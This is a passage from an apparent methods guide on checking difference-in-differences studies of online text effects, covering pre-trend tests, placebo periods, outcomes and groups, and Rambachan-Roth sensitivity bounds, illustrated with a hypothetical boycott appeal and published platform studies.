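A check on all authors can miss a drift among the most misleading quarter. Suppose that, relative to their comparison accounts, this quarter had been posting 3% more each week and the other three quarters 1% less. If all four quarters post equally often, the average would show no drift. The 10.2% rise therefore needs its own check. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which reweights the comparison accounts to follow the group's earlier path, also found a rise, of about 2.5 posts a week. This makes a simple continuing drift a less likely explanation, but a news event that stirred up these authors around the time of the correction is no less likely. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot exclude such influences. They also could not observe whether authors noticed the notes.

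### What a passed check can miss

Some influences, like the poisoned river in the boycott example, first appear in the week of exposure, so data from earlier weeks cannot show them. Roth gives two more examples in teaching slides. A government may change a second policy on the same date as the one under study, or one group may be more vulnerable to recessions when the only recession comes after the treatment. In both cases, the earlier trends can be perfectly parallel.

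Trends can also diverge early on but be parallel when it matters. For example, a company scandal might have widened the gap in week −3 but ended by week −1. The guide to the did package, the R software for Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, makes both points and treats the check as one piece of evidence about a study's credibility.

The weight that evidence deserves depends on why people read the text. A flat trend is fairly informative if they read because of a lasting interest, since the earlier weeks show how that interest affected posting in ordinary conditions. But if they read because of something that happened that day, the earlier weeks contain almost no information about it, however many weeks there are.

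The check can miss a drift even if it was there all along. A test's power is the probability that it detects a problem of a given size. With standard errors of 0.12 and a true drift of 0.1 posts a week, the joint test on the boycott data would have a power of a little under 60%. With half as many users, its power would be about 30%.

Ghose Chowdhury measured the power of the joint test in simulated platform data from September 2026. With 1,000 units, the test detected a drift of 0.05 SD per period in 63% of samples, so it missed the drift in more than a third. In a study with five periods on each side of exposure, the average period after exposure comes five periods later than the average one before it, so this drift would create a false effect of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 SD. That is larger than the 0.10 to 0.20 SD he gives as the typical effect of a change to a recommendation system on click-through.

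A high p-value does not rule out a drift large enough to bias the results. In an example from 2023 slides by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the p-value was 0.7, but the data were consistent both with no drift and with drifts that would cause substantial bias if they continued. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, ran simulations based on papers in leading economics journals and concluded that low power is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

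An analyst can at least report how large a drift the check could have missed. Roth's *pretrends* software calculates a check's power to detect any drift the user specifies, and the bias to expect from that drift in studies that pass. In the boycott example, the joint test reaches 80% power only when the drift is at least about 0.125 posts a week, a quarter of the estimated effect.

### When only the studies that pass survive

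Researchers often abandon a design that fails the check and publish results from one that passes. This selection can make the published estimates worse.

Suppose the appeal has no effect and the true gap grows steadily from 1.0 to 1.3 over the four earlier weeks, then reaches 1.4 in week 0. With week −1 as the baseline, the estimate should average 0.1, all of it bias. Now suppose chance errors of +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15 make all four earlier gaps come out at 1.15. The check finds no drift and passes, and the estimate is 1.4 − 1.15 = 0.25. The negative error in week −1 both hid the drift and inflated the estimate. In other samples, the week −1 gap is too high by chance, which lowers the estimate. But this also makes the drift look steeper, so the check tends to fail and these samples are not available to balance the others.

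Roth (2018), in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?*, proved that this happens whenever the gap was lower in every earlier period than in the baseline, provided that chance errors are independent and equally variable over time. He did not prove it for studies that follow the same people and have errors that carry over between periods, but he expected it to hold unless the carry-over is large. He also ran a million simulations of a treatment with no effect and a drift of 0.065 per period, about half the standard error of the estimate. A sample passed if none of its earlier coefficients was individually significant.

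| Earlier coefficients checked | Samples that pass | Average estimate among them | False positives among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.065 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 92% | 0.073 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 35% | 0.136 | 15.4% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 0.278 | 60.8% |

A false positive here is a statistically significant estimate of an effect that does not exist. Without a check, 81 of 1,000 such studies (8.1%) would be false positives. If the check tests four pre-exposure coefficients, 352 of the 1,000 would pass, and about 54 of those (15%) would be false positives. The check therefore reduces the number of false positives, but the studies that pass are more likely to be false positives and their estimates are more exaggerated. If the trends are parallel, passing the check introduces no bias, and the false-positive rate drops slightly below 5%.

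Trying several comparison groups until one passes the check makes an analyst more likely to accept a drifting design. In the simulation with four earlier coefficients, a drifting design passed 35% of the time. If an analyst tried three such designs with independent errors, at least one would pass 73% of the time.

Ghose Chowdhury's simulations at first seem to contradict Roth's. With no true effect and a drift of 0.10 SD per period, 71.7% of all samples gave a false positive, compared with 24.9% of those that passed the check. The rate was about two thirds lower among samples that passed, whereas in Roth's simulation with four coefficients it was nearly twice as high among them.

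The difference probably comes from the baselines and from chance errors that persist from one period to the next in Ghose Chowdhury's data. Roth compared the period after treatment with the single period before it, while Ghose Chowdhury's regression compares the average after exposure with the average of all earlier periods. In the boycott example, the earlier gaps average 1.15 with or without the chance errors, so comparing week 0 with that average gives 1.4 − 1.15 = 0.25 either way. But if half of the −0.15 error in week −1 persists into week 0, the week 0 gap becomes 1.325 and the estimate falls to 0.175.

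In that sample, the earlier gaps are all equal, so using week −1 as the baseline also gives 0.175. This method's usual bias is only 0.1, so passing the check by chance makes its bias larger than usual, while making the other method's bias smaller than usual.

The mix of sample sizes may also contribute. If the 24.9% combines large and small studies, small studies will be over-represented among those that pass, and small studies are also less likely to find a false effect significant. That would lower the false-positive rate without reducing the bias in the estimates. Still, 24.9% is about five times the nominal 5%, so passing the check offers much less protection than it appears to.

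A study can continue after a failed check. Roth and colleagues note that when trends visibly differ, the data may still be informative about the effect if the analyst can bound how much the drift could change.

### Requiring evidence that the drift is small

An ordinary check starts by assuming parallel trends and rejects them only if the data disprove them. A small, noisy study therefore passes easily, while a very large one can fail because of a trivial drift. In *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, Dette and Schumann (2023) reverse the burden of proof. The analyst sets a threshold below which a drift would be negligible, then starts by assuming the drift is at least that large. The study passes only if the data rule this out.

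They offer three ways to measure the deviation from parallel trends:

- The largest deviation, which is 0.3 in the boycott table.
- The average deviation, which is −0.2. This works only if all deviations have the same sign, because a −0.3 and a +0.3 would cancel.
- The root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared deviation. Here it is 0.22, and opposite signs cannot cancel.

A simple version of the test for the largest deviation adds 1.645 standard errors to the absolute value of each coefficient and requires every total to be below the threshold. With standard errors of 0.12, week −4 gives 0.3 + 0.20 = 0.50. The study would pass only if the analyst treated a deviation of 0.50 posts as negligible, which is unreasonable when the estimated effect is also 0.5.

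That comparison is a little too strict, because week −4 is three weeks from the baseline and the effect is measured over one week. Weekly changes in the gap are a fairer measure. Each is 0.1, also with a standard error of 0.12, so the smallest threshold at which the check would pass is 0.30, still more than half of the estimated effect.

Reversing the burden of proof helps most clearly on large platforms. Suppose the study had a hundred times as many users, so that the standard errors fell to 0.012, and the drift was only 0.01 posts a week. The week −4 coefficient would be −0.03, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so that week would fail an ordinary check. But it would pass the equivalence test with any threshold above 0.05, which is a tenth of the estimated effect.

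The same arithmetic shows that the check is imprecise in the study of corrected authors too, despite the study's size. In the sample without repeat corrections, posting in week −4 was 2.5% below the baseline, and the data are also consistent with a shortfall of about 5.5%. The margin of error for the most misleading quarter is a little over twice as large as for all authors. Even if the estimated drift in that quarter were exactly zero, deviations of around 7% would remain possible, about two-thirds the size of a 10.2% effect.

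This method requires someone to choose a threshold. Almost any study passes if the threshold is too generous, and only enormous studies can pass if it is too strict. Dette and Schumann note that regulators often specify thresholds in medical statistics, and they hope economists will also converge on sensible values. There is no agreed figure for how much drift in boycott posts is negligible. When no threshold is defensible, Dette and Schumann recommend reporting the smallest one that would pass and comparing it with the estimated effect. That is better than choosing a threshold after seeing the data, which would make the test meaningless.

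An equivalence test is still a screen, so the studies that pass may have passed by luck. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, address this by changing what the analyst reports. The analyst first sets a maximum acceptable drift. If the estimated drift before exposure exceeds it, the analyst reports no estimate of the effect. Otherwise, the analyst reports an interval wide enough to allow for the drift and for the uncertainty in measuring it. In large samples, these intervals contain the true effect as often as they should, even among studies that pass.

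Mikhaeil and Harshaw tried the procedure on a Vietnamese pilot programme from 2009 that abolished elected councils in some districts. Earlier trends were almost parallel for the existence of cultural and educational programmes and slightly off for access to tap water. Both outcomes passed the check, and both final intervals included zero. Trends for agricultural advice centres had been so different that the procedure gave no estimate. The procedure's guarantee assumes that if the earlier drift was acceptably small, the later drift is no worse. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this assumption, just as nobody can verify parallel trends. The river story in the boycott example would violate the assumption.

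The earlier weeks can also help show whether the change at exposure is unusually large. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes ranking the change in the gap at exposure among the changes in earlier periods, in a way that allows for a stable drift. In effect, this treats every earlier week as a possible exposure date. In the boycott table, the change of 0.5 is the largest of four. If the appeal had no effect and week 0 was otherwise a typical week, that would happen one time in four, so four earlier weeks are far too few to support a conclusion. To reach the 5% level, the change at exposure would have to be the largest of at least 20, which requires 20 weeks of records from before the appeal.

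## Placebo periods and placebo outcomes

An analyst can treat an earlier date as the exposure date for an entire analysis, as well as for a single week's change in the gap. Any effect the analysis finds there is an error. The procedure has five steps:

1. Drop all data from the real exposure date onwards.
2. Choose a false exposure date with enough data on both sides.
3. Rerun the whole analysis, including any matching, as if exposure had happened then.
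4. Repeat this for many false dates.
5. Compare the real estimate with the placebo estimates.

Without the first step, a placebo window could run past the real date and pick up part of the real effect.

In the boycott example, a false exposure between weeks −2 and −1 gives a placebo estimate of 0.1, because readers' posting rose by 0.2 between those weeks and non-readers' by 0.1. The two earlier false dates also give 0.1, compared with 0.5 at the real date.

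These are the same week-to-week changes in the gap that the trend check uses, so here the placebos add nothing. They add more when the real analysis covers a longer period. Suppose the analyst compares the four weeks after exposure with the four weeks before. The midpoints of those periods are four weeks apart, so a drift of 0.1 posts a week creates a false effect of 0.4 posts. An eight-week placebo window split the same way would also give 0.4, but a placebo that compares adjacent weeks would give only 0.1.

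Rerunning the matching also exposes errors that the matching creates. In the earlier regression-to-the-mean example, matching on one noisy week produced a false effect of 0.65 in the next. An analyst who rematches on week −3 and measures the "effect" in week −2 will get 0.65 again, before the appeal existed.

Some studies can use only a short placebo period. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated how much less people share a post on X once a Community Note appears on it. As a check, they treated each note as if it had appeared one hour earlier and found no effect in the hour before the real note. But their main results cover the 48 hours after a note, and a one-hour placebo can easily miss an error that takes a day to build up.

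### Sixty-six false launches of ChatGPT

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, examined whether people asked each other for less help once ChatGPT was available. They compared 90 hobby communities on Reddit, such as r/knitting, with three other kinds: 26 informational communities such as r/legaladvice, 29 support communities such as r/GriefSupport, and six curiosity communities such as r/explainlikeimfive. They measured the change in monthly posts from the period December 2021 to May 2022 to the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

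They then ran the same analysis at 66 false launch dates. For each date, they used six months of data and the same six calendar months a year later, all from before ChatGPT's release. The estimates are in log points, where 0.05 is a rise of about 5%.

| Compared with hobby communities | Real launch | Average placebo | Range of placebos | Placebos below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | +0.050 | −0.004 | −0.133 to +0.093 | 65% |
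| Support | −0.018 | +0.104 | −0.187 to +0.242 | 18% |
| Curiosity | −0.202 | −0.197 | −0.285 to −0.108 | 100% |

After ChatGPT launched, the curiosity communities lost 18.3% of their posts relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002). All 66 placebo estimates were also negative, and the launch estimate falls within their range. The curiosity communities had been losing about 18% a year relative to the hobby communities since long before ChatGPT existed, so the fall after launch is not good evidence that people had started taking their idle questions to ChatGPT. The low p-value means the fall was probably more than chance variation between communities, but it doesn't identify the cause.

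ChatGPT may still have had some effect. The study could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.090 log points in the rate of decline, so it could have missed a loss of several percent.

The result for informational communities is more useful. Their posts rose by 5.1% relative to hobby communities, and the 95% interval excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. Judging by the placebos, this limit is only slightly optimistic. If the launch window contained as much upward error as the worst placebo window, +0.093, the true effect would be 0.050 − 0.093 = −0.043, a fall of about 4%. Even that is only half the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn estimated for Reddit advice communities by comparing them with themselves a year earlier.

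Ibrahim and Zaki relied on this comparison partly because its placebo estimates averaged close to zero. Choosing a design that way carries the same risk as trying comparison groups until one passes a trend check. They had kept 60% of the communities out of their exploratory work to guard against this. The estimate in those communities was +0.084, so the choice doesn't seem to have hidden a decline.

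### Ranking the real estimate among the placebos

A simple way to judge whether the real estimate is unusual is to count how many placebo estimates are at least as far from zero:

p = (1 + number of placebos at least as far from zero) ÷ (1 + number of placebos)

With the boycott example's three placebos, p cannot fall below the one in four found earlier.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, ran into the same limit with 19 false policy dates. In May 2025, the Chinese platform Weibo began paying users 5 to 50 yuan for approved annotations, which correct other people's posts. The researchers had no comparison group, so they used the 90 days before the policy to predict what would have happened over the next 90 days without it, and compared the prediction with what did happen. They then repeated this at each of the false dates, which were 21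 days apart.

Users wrote 139.5% more annotations than predicted, a larger gap than at any false date. The p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which is the lowest possible in this study, however large the effect.

The ranking was still informative for another outcome, the number of comments on annotations. Comments were 61.7% below the prediction, and the model's 90% interval, from −73.7% to −39.3%, was well below zero. But three of the 19 false dates produced larger departures, all upwards, so p was 0.20. The model's interval had understated the uncertainty in predicting comments.

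Even a p-value of 0.05 overstates the evidence, because the placebo windows overlap. Each covers 180 days and shares 159 of them with the next, so one unusual month affects many placebo estimates. The 19 windows together span 558 days, enough for only three that don't overlap. With three independent placebos, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25. Moving the false date a day at a time would produce hundreds of placebos and a tiny minimum p-value without adding any data. Lin and colleagues therefore treat their p-values as rankings, not as significance tests.

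The Reddit windows also overlap. Windows one month apart share ten of their twelve months, so the 66 negative estimates for curiosity communities are far from independent. Of the five windows that begin in December, as the real one did, at most three share no months with each other. However, the overlap does not bias the average placebo estimate. For informational communities, the five December windows averaged +0.011, close to the −0.004 average for all 66.

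Placebo windows can also share data with the real analysis. In the boycott example, week −1 is both the last week of the latest placebo window and the baseline for the real estimate. If chance lowered the gap that week by 0.05, it lowered the placebo estimate by 0.05 and raised the real estimate by 0.05. The same chance drop that inflated the real estimate may therefore be why the placebo estimate is close to zero. Ending the placebo windows a week earlier avoids this.

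### Choosing the false dates

An analyst who picks a few dates by hand can, even unintentionally, pick ones that make the study look good. It is safer to fix a rule in advance, such as the first day of every month, and report every date that fits it.

The false windows should resemble the real one in length and season. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that using different calendar months would have biased a comparison between informational and support communities by about 4%, because the two kinds of community are busy at different times of year. Lin and colleagues put all their false dates on Wednesdays because the real policy began on a Wednesday.

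If people might have seen the text early, the last weeks before the recorded date are not a true placebo. A copy of the appeal leaked in week −1, for example, would create a real effect that looked like an error. Very old dates are also weak placebos, because the platform and its users may have changed so much that an error found then has little relevance now.

### Subtracting the average placebo

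Subtracting the average placebo estimate from the real estimate gives the right effect only if the earlier drift would have continued at its average rate. If the placebos average 0.1 and the real estimate is 0.5, the result is 0.4, the same as extending the earlier drift in a straight line.

For the support communities on Reddit, the result depends on whether their earlier growth would have continued without ChatGPT. Their launch estimate was −0.018 and their average placebo estimate was +0.104, so subtraction gives −0.122, a fall of more than 11%. But these communities had stopped gaining on the hobby communities by about the time of the launch. If their growth would have levelled off anyway, the subtraction makes an ordinary levelling-off look like harm from ChatGPT. The placebo estimates are equally consistent with real harm, where the communities would otherwise have kept growing.

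Subtracting the placebo estimate from the real one can make the error worse. In the earlier example of a feed that shows the appeal to whoever posted most in week −1, the gap of 1.3 in that week then shrinks by half, so an appeal with no effect gets an estimate of −0.65. The gap also grows before the appeal, from an expected 0.65 in week −2 to 1.3 in week −1, so a false exposure between those weeks gives an estimate of +0.65. Subtracting this from the real estimate gives −1.3, twice the original error.

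Ibrahim and Zaki decided against removing a straight-line trend from each kind of community. Fitting a line to the earlier months pushes the placebo estimates for those months towards zero, so passing the placebo test afterwards would prove little. The trend also might not continue past the launch.

They did subtract a placebo in one secondary analysis, which compared 2021–22 with 2024–25. Posts to informational communities rose by 0.218 log points relative to hobby communities, or 0.126 after the subtraction. The earlier data had room for only one placebo window of that length, so they could not tell whether its drift was typical or calculate a margin of error for the corrected figure. The length of the window matters because drift accumulates. The placebo estimate for curiosity communities in the same window was −0.561, close to three years of their usual drift (3 × −0.197 = −0.59).

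### When a placebo estimate is significant

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries at the top of search results. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, estimated their effect on Reddit using data from 105,012 communities. The summaries can cite ordinary communities but not those with mainly adult content, so the adult communities served as the comparison group. After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries on 15 August 2024, ordinary communities gained 12.6 comments a day (12.0%) and 6.7 commenters a day (12.4%) relative to the adult ones.

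Zhang and colleagues tried three false dates, using the 30 days on either side of each: Reddit's licensing deal with Google on 22 February 2024, a change to Google's search rankings on 5 March, and Reddit's stock market flotation on 21 March. None of the estimates for comments was significant. For commenters, the estimate at the flotation was −0.78 a day (p = 0.003). Because this error is negative and the main result is positive, they conclude that the main result is a "conservative lower bound".

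The conclusion would follow if the decline had continued. The main analysis compares 227 days before the expansion with 351 days after it. The midpoints of those periods are 289 days apart, compared with 30 days in the placebos, so a steady drift would distort the main estimate almost ten times as much as a placebo estimate. If commenters had fallen by 0.78 every 30 days, the main estimate would be too low by about 7.5, and the true effect would be more than twice the reported one.

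But the decline did not continue. From January to April, the gap in commenters between ordinary and adult communities shrank by 0.375 a month. From January to July, the slope was almost zero (−0.019), so the gap must have grown again between April and July. It was already rising when the supposed effect began, so a placebo from March cannot show the direction of the error in August.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the launch of AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May. If they are right, the baseline already contains part of the effect and the main estimate is too low, though for a different reason. If something else was increasing activity in ordinary communities and its influence was still growing, the estimate is too high. One candidate is the March ranking change, which sent Reddit much more search traffic. Using 14 May as the exposure date removes the disputed months from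 the baseline and gives increases of 10.1% in comments and 10.5% in commenters. The choice of the August date therefore doesn't fully explain the increase, but the evidence doesn't establish that the main estimate is a lower bound.

The insignificant placebo results for comments are weaker evidence against drift between the two groups than they appear. A drift of 1.3 comments every 30 days would produce the entire effect of 12.6, and the margins of error at all three false dates include a drift of that size. The three dates also fall within 28 days of each other, so their windows share about a month of data. Because each date marks a real event, these placebos mainly test whether that event disturbed the comparison. Regularly spaced dates would better show how much the two groups drift apart in ordinary times.

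Ibrahim and Zaki counted requests for help and other posts, Lin and colleagues studied paid correction work, and Zhang and colleagues counted comments in communities that search summaries could cite. None of these studies measures AI-written persuasion, but they are relevant to the method. They suggest that false effects of 10% or 20% are quite possible on a live platform, and an effect of AI-written text on its readers could easily be smaller than that.

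### Placebo outcomes

A placebo outcome is a behaviour that the text could not plausibly change. The analyst keeps the real exposure date and reruns the analysis on this behaviour. If readers' behaviour still appears to change, the two groups were diverging for some other reason.

A placebo outcome is informative only if the suspected bias would affect it too. In the boycott example, the appeal does not mention football, so it should not affect posts about football. Those posts can show whether readers were more active online that week than non-readers. They cannot detect the influence of news about the company, because that news would not make anyone post about football either. An analyst therefore has to name the suspected bias first, then look for an outcome that the bias would change but the text would not.

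A campaign against ethnic hatred in Nigeria shows how hard the first requirement can be to meet. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on X with 73,136 users who had engaged with hate posts. For 20 weeks, users in the treatment group could receive video adverts in which celebrities asked people to stop posting hate. The researchers also followed 400 accounts outside the trial that participants often reposted. Participants' reposts of such an account's hateful posts fell by 2.9% for every extra percentage point of its audience that was in the treatment group.

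The placebo outcome was the total number of posts the 400 accounts wrote. The adverts never targeted these accounts, so the researchers expected no change, and they found none (p = 0.75). Total posting would not have worked as a placebo outcome for the participants, because the treatment group cut its posting by 4.6%. An analyst who had assumed that an anti-hate advert affects only hate would have mistaken this real effect for bias. The assumption of no change is not entirely safe even for the 400 accounts, because people may post less when fewer others repost them.

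Jahani and colleagues also ran the analysis on two periods before the campaign and found no significant effects. In the second, the 95% interval for participants' hate reposts ran from −3.4% to +3.7%. That interval includes the real campaign's −2.9%, so this placebo could not rule out a false effect that large, and readers could not see this from the lack of significance alone.

### Placebo groups

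To form a placebo group, the analyst assigns false exposure dates to people or organisations that were never exposed. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, used one to check their estimate that news publishers lost about 7% of their traffic in the six weeks after blocking AI companies' web crawlers. They gave random blocking dates to publishers that never blocked the crawlers, reran the analysis, and repeated this 50 times. None of the estimates was significant.

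The placebo provides weak support because only six of the 30 publishers in the main sample did not block crawlers. Zhao and Berman describe these estimates as particularly noisy, and some were negative. A larger version added pre-blocking data from the other 24 publishers, and none of its 50 draws produced a fall as large as the real one.

Random dates also miss the circumstances in which people read. Publishers chose when to block, and readers open an appeal on a particular day for a reason, but a random date for a non-reader will usually fall on an uneventful day. The placebo then reproduces the ordinary ups and downs of posting without whatever prompted the reading. The study of corrected authors on X came closer, because its comparison accounts had also just published a misleading post before their pretend correction dates.

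### An event in the week of exposure

Suppose the gap between readers and non-readers had been exactly 1.3 posts in all four weeks before the appeal, so that every placebo estimate was zero. Suppose it then grew to 1.8 in week 0 because of the news about the poisoned river. If readers would have written just as many boycott posts without the appeal, its effect is zero, but difference-in-differences gives 0.5. Adding 50 earlier weeks with the same gap of 1.3 would produce 50 more placebo estimates of zero, and the estimated effect would still be 0.5.

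To expose such an error, the analyst needs a behaviour, a group or a period that the news affected and the appeal did not:

| Possible placebo | Why it could expose the news effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott posts that readers wrote after the story broke but before they opened the appeal | The appeal cannot have caused them | Needs exact times, and anger may take hours to turn into posts |
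| Readers' posts about pollution by other companies | The story may prompt them, and the appeal does not discuss other companies | The appeal may make people more interested in pollution generally |
| People who read the news story but never had the appeal in their feeds | They had the news without the appeal | The feed may have skipped them because they were less interested |
| People who clicked on the appeal after the platform had removed it | They chose to read it and could not | Late clickers may be less committed |
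| An earlier week when the company was in the news and no appeal existed | The same people reacted to news alone | The earlier story may have been less serious |

People who clicked too late are especially useful because they made the same choice as readers. Suppose their average posting rose by 0.5 between weeks −1 and 0, while non-readers' rose by 0.2. The placebo estimate is 0.3, although none of these people read the appeal. If the news affected late clickers as much as it affected readers, 0.3 of the original estimate of 0.5 was due to the news and 0.2 to the appeal. If late clickers cared less about the story than readers did, the news accounts for more than 0.3 and the appeal for less than 0.2.

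This kind of subtraction seldom works with a placebo outcome. If readers' posts about other polluters rise by 0.6 more than non-readers' posts do, something other than the appeal probably caused the difference. But we can't tell from the 0.6 how many extra boycott posts the news caused, because the two kinds of post may respond to it very differently.

Analysts can also look for other causes directly. Zhao and Berman compared each publisher's file of instructions for web crawlers in the month before it blocked AI companies with the same file in the month after. Of the 24 publishers, 19 had changed nothing else in the file, so a simultaneous change to their search-engine rules is unlikely to explain the lost traffic. The file would not show a new homepage or a big news story, though. For the boycott appeal, analysts could similarly search news archives for stories about the company in week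 0.

Private events, such as flu or a bad experience with the company's product, leave no such trace, so archives and earlier scandals cannot reveal them. Posts that people wrote just before reading might reveal them. The behaviour of people who clicked too late might also help, since they could have had the same private reasons for clicking.

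## How large a hidden difference would overturn the estimate

An analyst can work out how strong the river story's influence would have to be to overturn the estimate, even when no placebo can show how much of readers' extra posting the story explains. The estimated effect of the boycott appeal is 0.5 posts. If readers' posting would have risen by 0.1 posts more than non-readers' in week 0 without the appeal, the true effect is 0.4. If it would have risen by 0.5 more, the true effect is zero. Any limit on the size of this difference therefore implies a range of possible effects.

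Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, use the drift in earlier periods to set a limit on the hidden difference. Their method gives a range of estimates whether or not a study passes a trend check, and the range is wider when the earlier trends were less parallel. They offer two main ways of setting the limit, and their free software, HonestDiD, calculates the range for each.

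### Limiting the drift to a multiple of earlier drift

One option is to assume that the drift in the week of exposure was no larger than some multiple of the largest weekly drift before it. This makes sense if the drift comes from irregular shocks, such as news stories, and the later shocks were probably about as big as the earlier ones. Rambachan and Roth call this a bound on relative magnitudes. With M as the multiple, the effect in the first week lies between

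estimate − M × largest earlier weekly drift

and

estimate + M × largest earlier weekly drift

In the boycott table, the largest weekly drift before the appeal is 0.1 posts. M is the largest hidden drift allowed in week 0, expressed as a multiple of that 0.1. M = 0 assumes parallel trends and gives an estimate of 0.5 posts, M = 1 gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and M = 2 gives 0.3 to 0.7. The range reaches zero at M = 5, called the breakdown value, so the appeal could have had no effect only if the hidden drift was at least 0.5 posts, five times the largest earlier drift.

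The range extends above 0.5 because the drift could go in either direction. If the analyst has good reason to think the drift could only have favoured readers, M = 1 gives 0.4 to 0.5. *Bayesian Sensitivity Analyses for Policy Evaluation with Difference-in-Differences* (2025) argues that fixed limits like these can be too conservative. A Bayesian analysis gives some drifts a higher probability than others, but the analyst has to choose those probabilities.

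Rambachan and Roth apply their method to Benzarti and Carloni's study of French restaurants, whose value-added tax fell from 19.6% to 5.5% in July 2009. Before the cut, restaurants' profits had not moved in parallel with those of other service firms, so the study failed an ordinary trend check (p < 0.01). But the change after the cut was larger than the earlier differences. With M = 1, the 95% interval for the effect on profits in 2009 runs from 0.07 to 0.31 log points, or about 7% to 36%. The breakdown value is about 2.

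### Limiting how sharply the drift can bend

Some differences between readers and non-readers build up slowly, like a growing interest in politics. For these, it is more natural to limit how much the weekly drift can change from one week to the next, a limit Rambachan and Roth call a smoothness restriction.

If the drift had continued at 0.1 posts a week, the appeal's effect in week 0 would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the drift could change by up to 0.05, it would have been between 0.05 and 0.15, and the effect would be between 0.35 and 0.45. With B as the largest allowed change, the range is

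estimate − last weekly drift ± B

It reaches zero at B = 0.4, when the weekly drift jumps from 0.1 to 0.5.

The range under B = 0.05 centres on 0.4 because it projects the earlier drift forward. The relative-magnitude range centres on 0.5 because it uses only the size of that drift, not its direction. An effect of 0.55 is therefore possible under M = 1 but not under B = 0.05.

An analyst who can't choose B can limit the bend to a multiple of the largest earlier bend. In the boycott table, the drift was exactly 0.1 every week, so the largest earlier bend is zero and every multiple gives the same misleadingly precise effect of 0.4.

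### Subtracting a fitted trend

Many researchers fit a straight line to the earlier gaps, extend it past the exposure date and subtract it. This is the special case B = 0, which assumes the drift continues in a straight line. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, calls this a very strong assumption, particularly when there are few earlier periods.

Subtracting a trend can reverse a finding. Rambachan and Roth re-examined Lovenheim and Willen's study of US laws that made school districts bargain with teachers' unions. By the ordinary estimate, the laws reduced women's employment 15 years later. But women's employment had already been falling in the affected states relative to the others. When Rambachan and Roth assumed that this fall would have continued in a straight line without the laws, the estimated effect became positive and statistically significant. It lost significance when they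 allowed the slope to change by about 0.01 percentage points from one period to the next.

To judge whether 0.01 is large, they compared it with the effect of better teaching. In earlier research, a one-SD improvement in teacher quality raised adult employment by 0.4 points, so a change of 0.01 equals the effect of a fortieth of an SD. A shift that small seems quite possible, so neither the negative nor the positive result is secure.

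Subtracting a trend can also remove a real effect that builds up gradually. Suppose the gap between readers and non-readers is steady for four weeks, and the appeal then adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 posts in the next four, an average effect of 0.25. A regression that fits one slope to all eight weeks and a single jump at exposure estimates a slope of 0.05 a week and a jump of only 0.05, so subtracting the trend removes four-fifths of the average effect.

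Fitting the line only to the weeks before the recorded exposure date avoids this, because its slope is then zero and the full 0.25 remains. But if copies of the appeal had already been circulating in those weeks, the slope would include some of the effect, and extending the line would subtract too much.

### Sampling error

The ranges so far leave out sampling error in the averages in the boycott table. With the standard error of 0.12 from the trend check, the ordinary 95% interval under parallel trends is 0.26 to 0.74. The other ranges need to widen by more than this because the analyst also has to estimate the earlier drift.

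If the drift continues in a straight line, estimating its slope from all four earlier weeks gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.66. Using only the change between weeks −2 and −1 gives −0.01 to 0.81. But if the drift can bend, older weeks are a less reliable guide to week 0, so HonestDiD uses weights that balance chance error against the largest possible bias from bending. With B = 0.05, the best weights give an interval of about 0.07 to 0.73, far wider than 0.35 to 0.45.

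Sampling error also reduces the breakdown value. With M = 1, the bottom of the relative-magnitude range is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the 0.1 is the drift between weeks −2 and −1, the standard error of that 0.4 is about 0.21, which is large because a chance dip in the week −1 gap both raises the estimated effect and lowers the estimated drift. The 0.4 is therefore only 1.9 standard errors from zero, so the breakdown value is close to 1 instead of 5.

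The software's example estimates how much the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, increased coverage among low-income adults without children. With M = 1, the 95% interval is 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The interval reaches zero just below M = 2. Under the smoothness restriction, the interval reaches zero when the yearly drift can change by between 2 and 3 percentage points. The guide to HonestDiD gives this limit as 0.03 percentage points, but the data record coverage as a share of people, so 0.03 means 3 percentage points.

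### Time since exposure

The ranges also widen as time passes, because the groups have longer to drift apart. Suppose the gap in the boycott example stays at 1.8 for two more weeks, so that the estimate remains 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, the ranges are:

| Limit on the drift | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B = 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.45 | −0.1 to 0.5 |

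With M = 1, each week can add 0.1 of drift in either direction. With B = 0.05, the weekly drift can grow to 0.15, then 0.20, then 0.25, for a total of 0.6 by week 2. The smoothness range is therefore the narrower one in week 0, but by week 2 it no longer excludes zero.

The same thing happened with the French restaurants. For the average effect over four years, the interval at M = 1 was about twice as wide as for 2009 alone, and it included zero. Claims about lasting effects of AI-written text will usually be harder to defend than claims about the first week.

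### How strong an unmeasured cause would have to be

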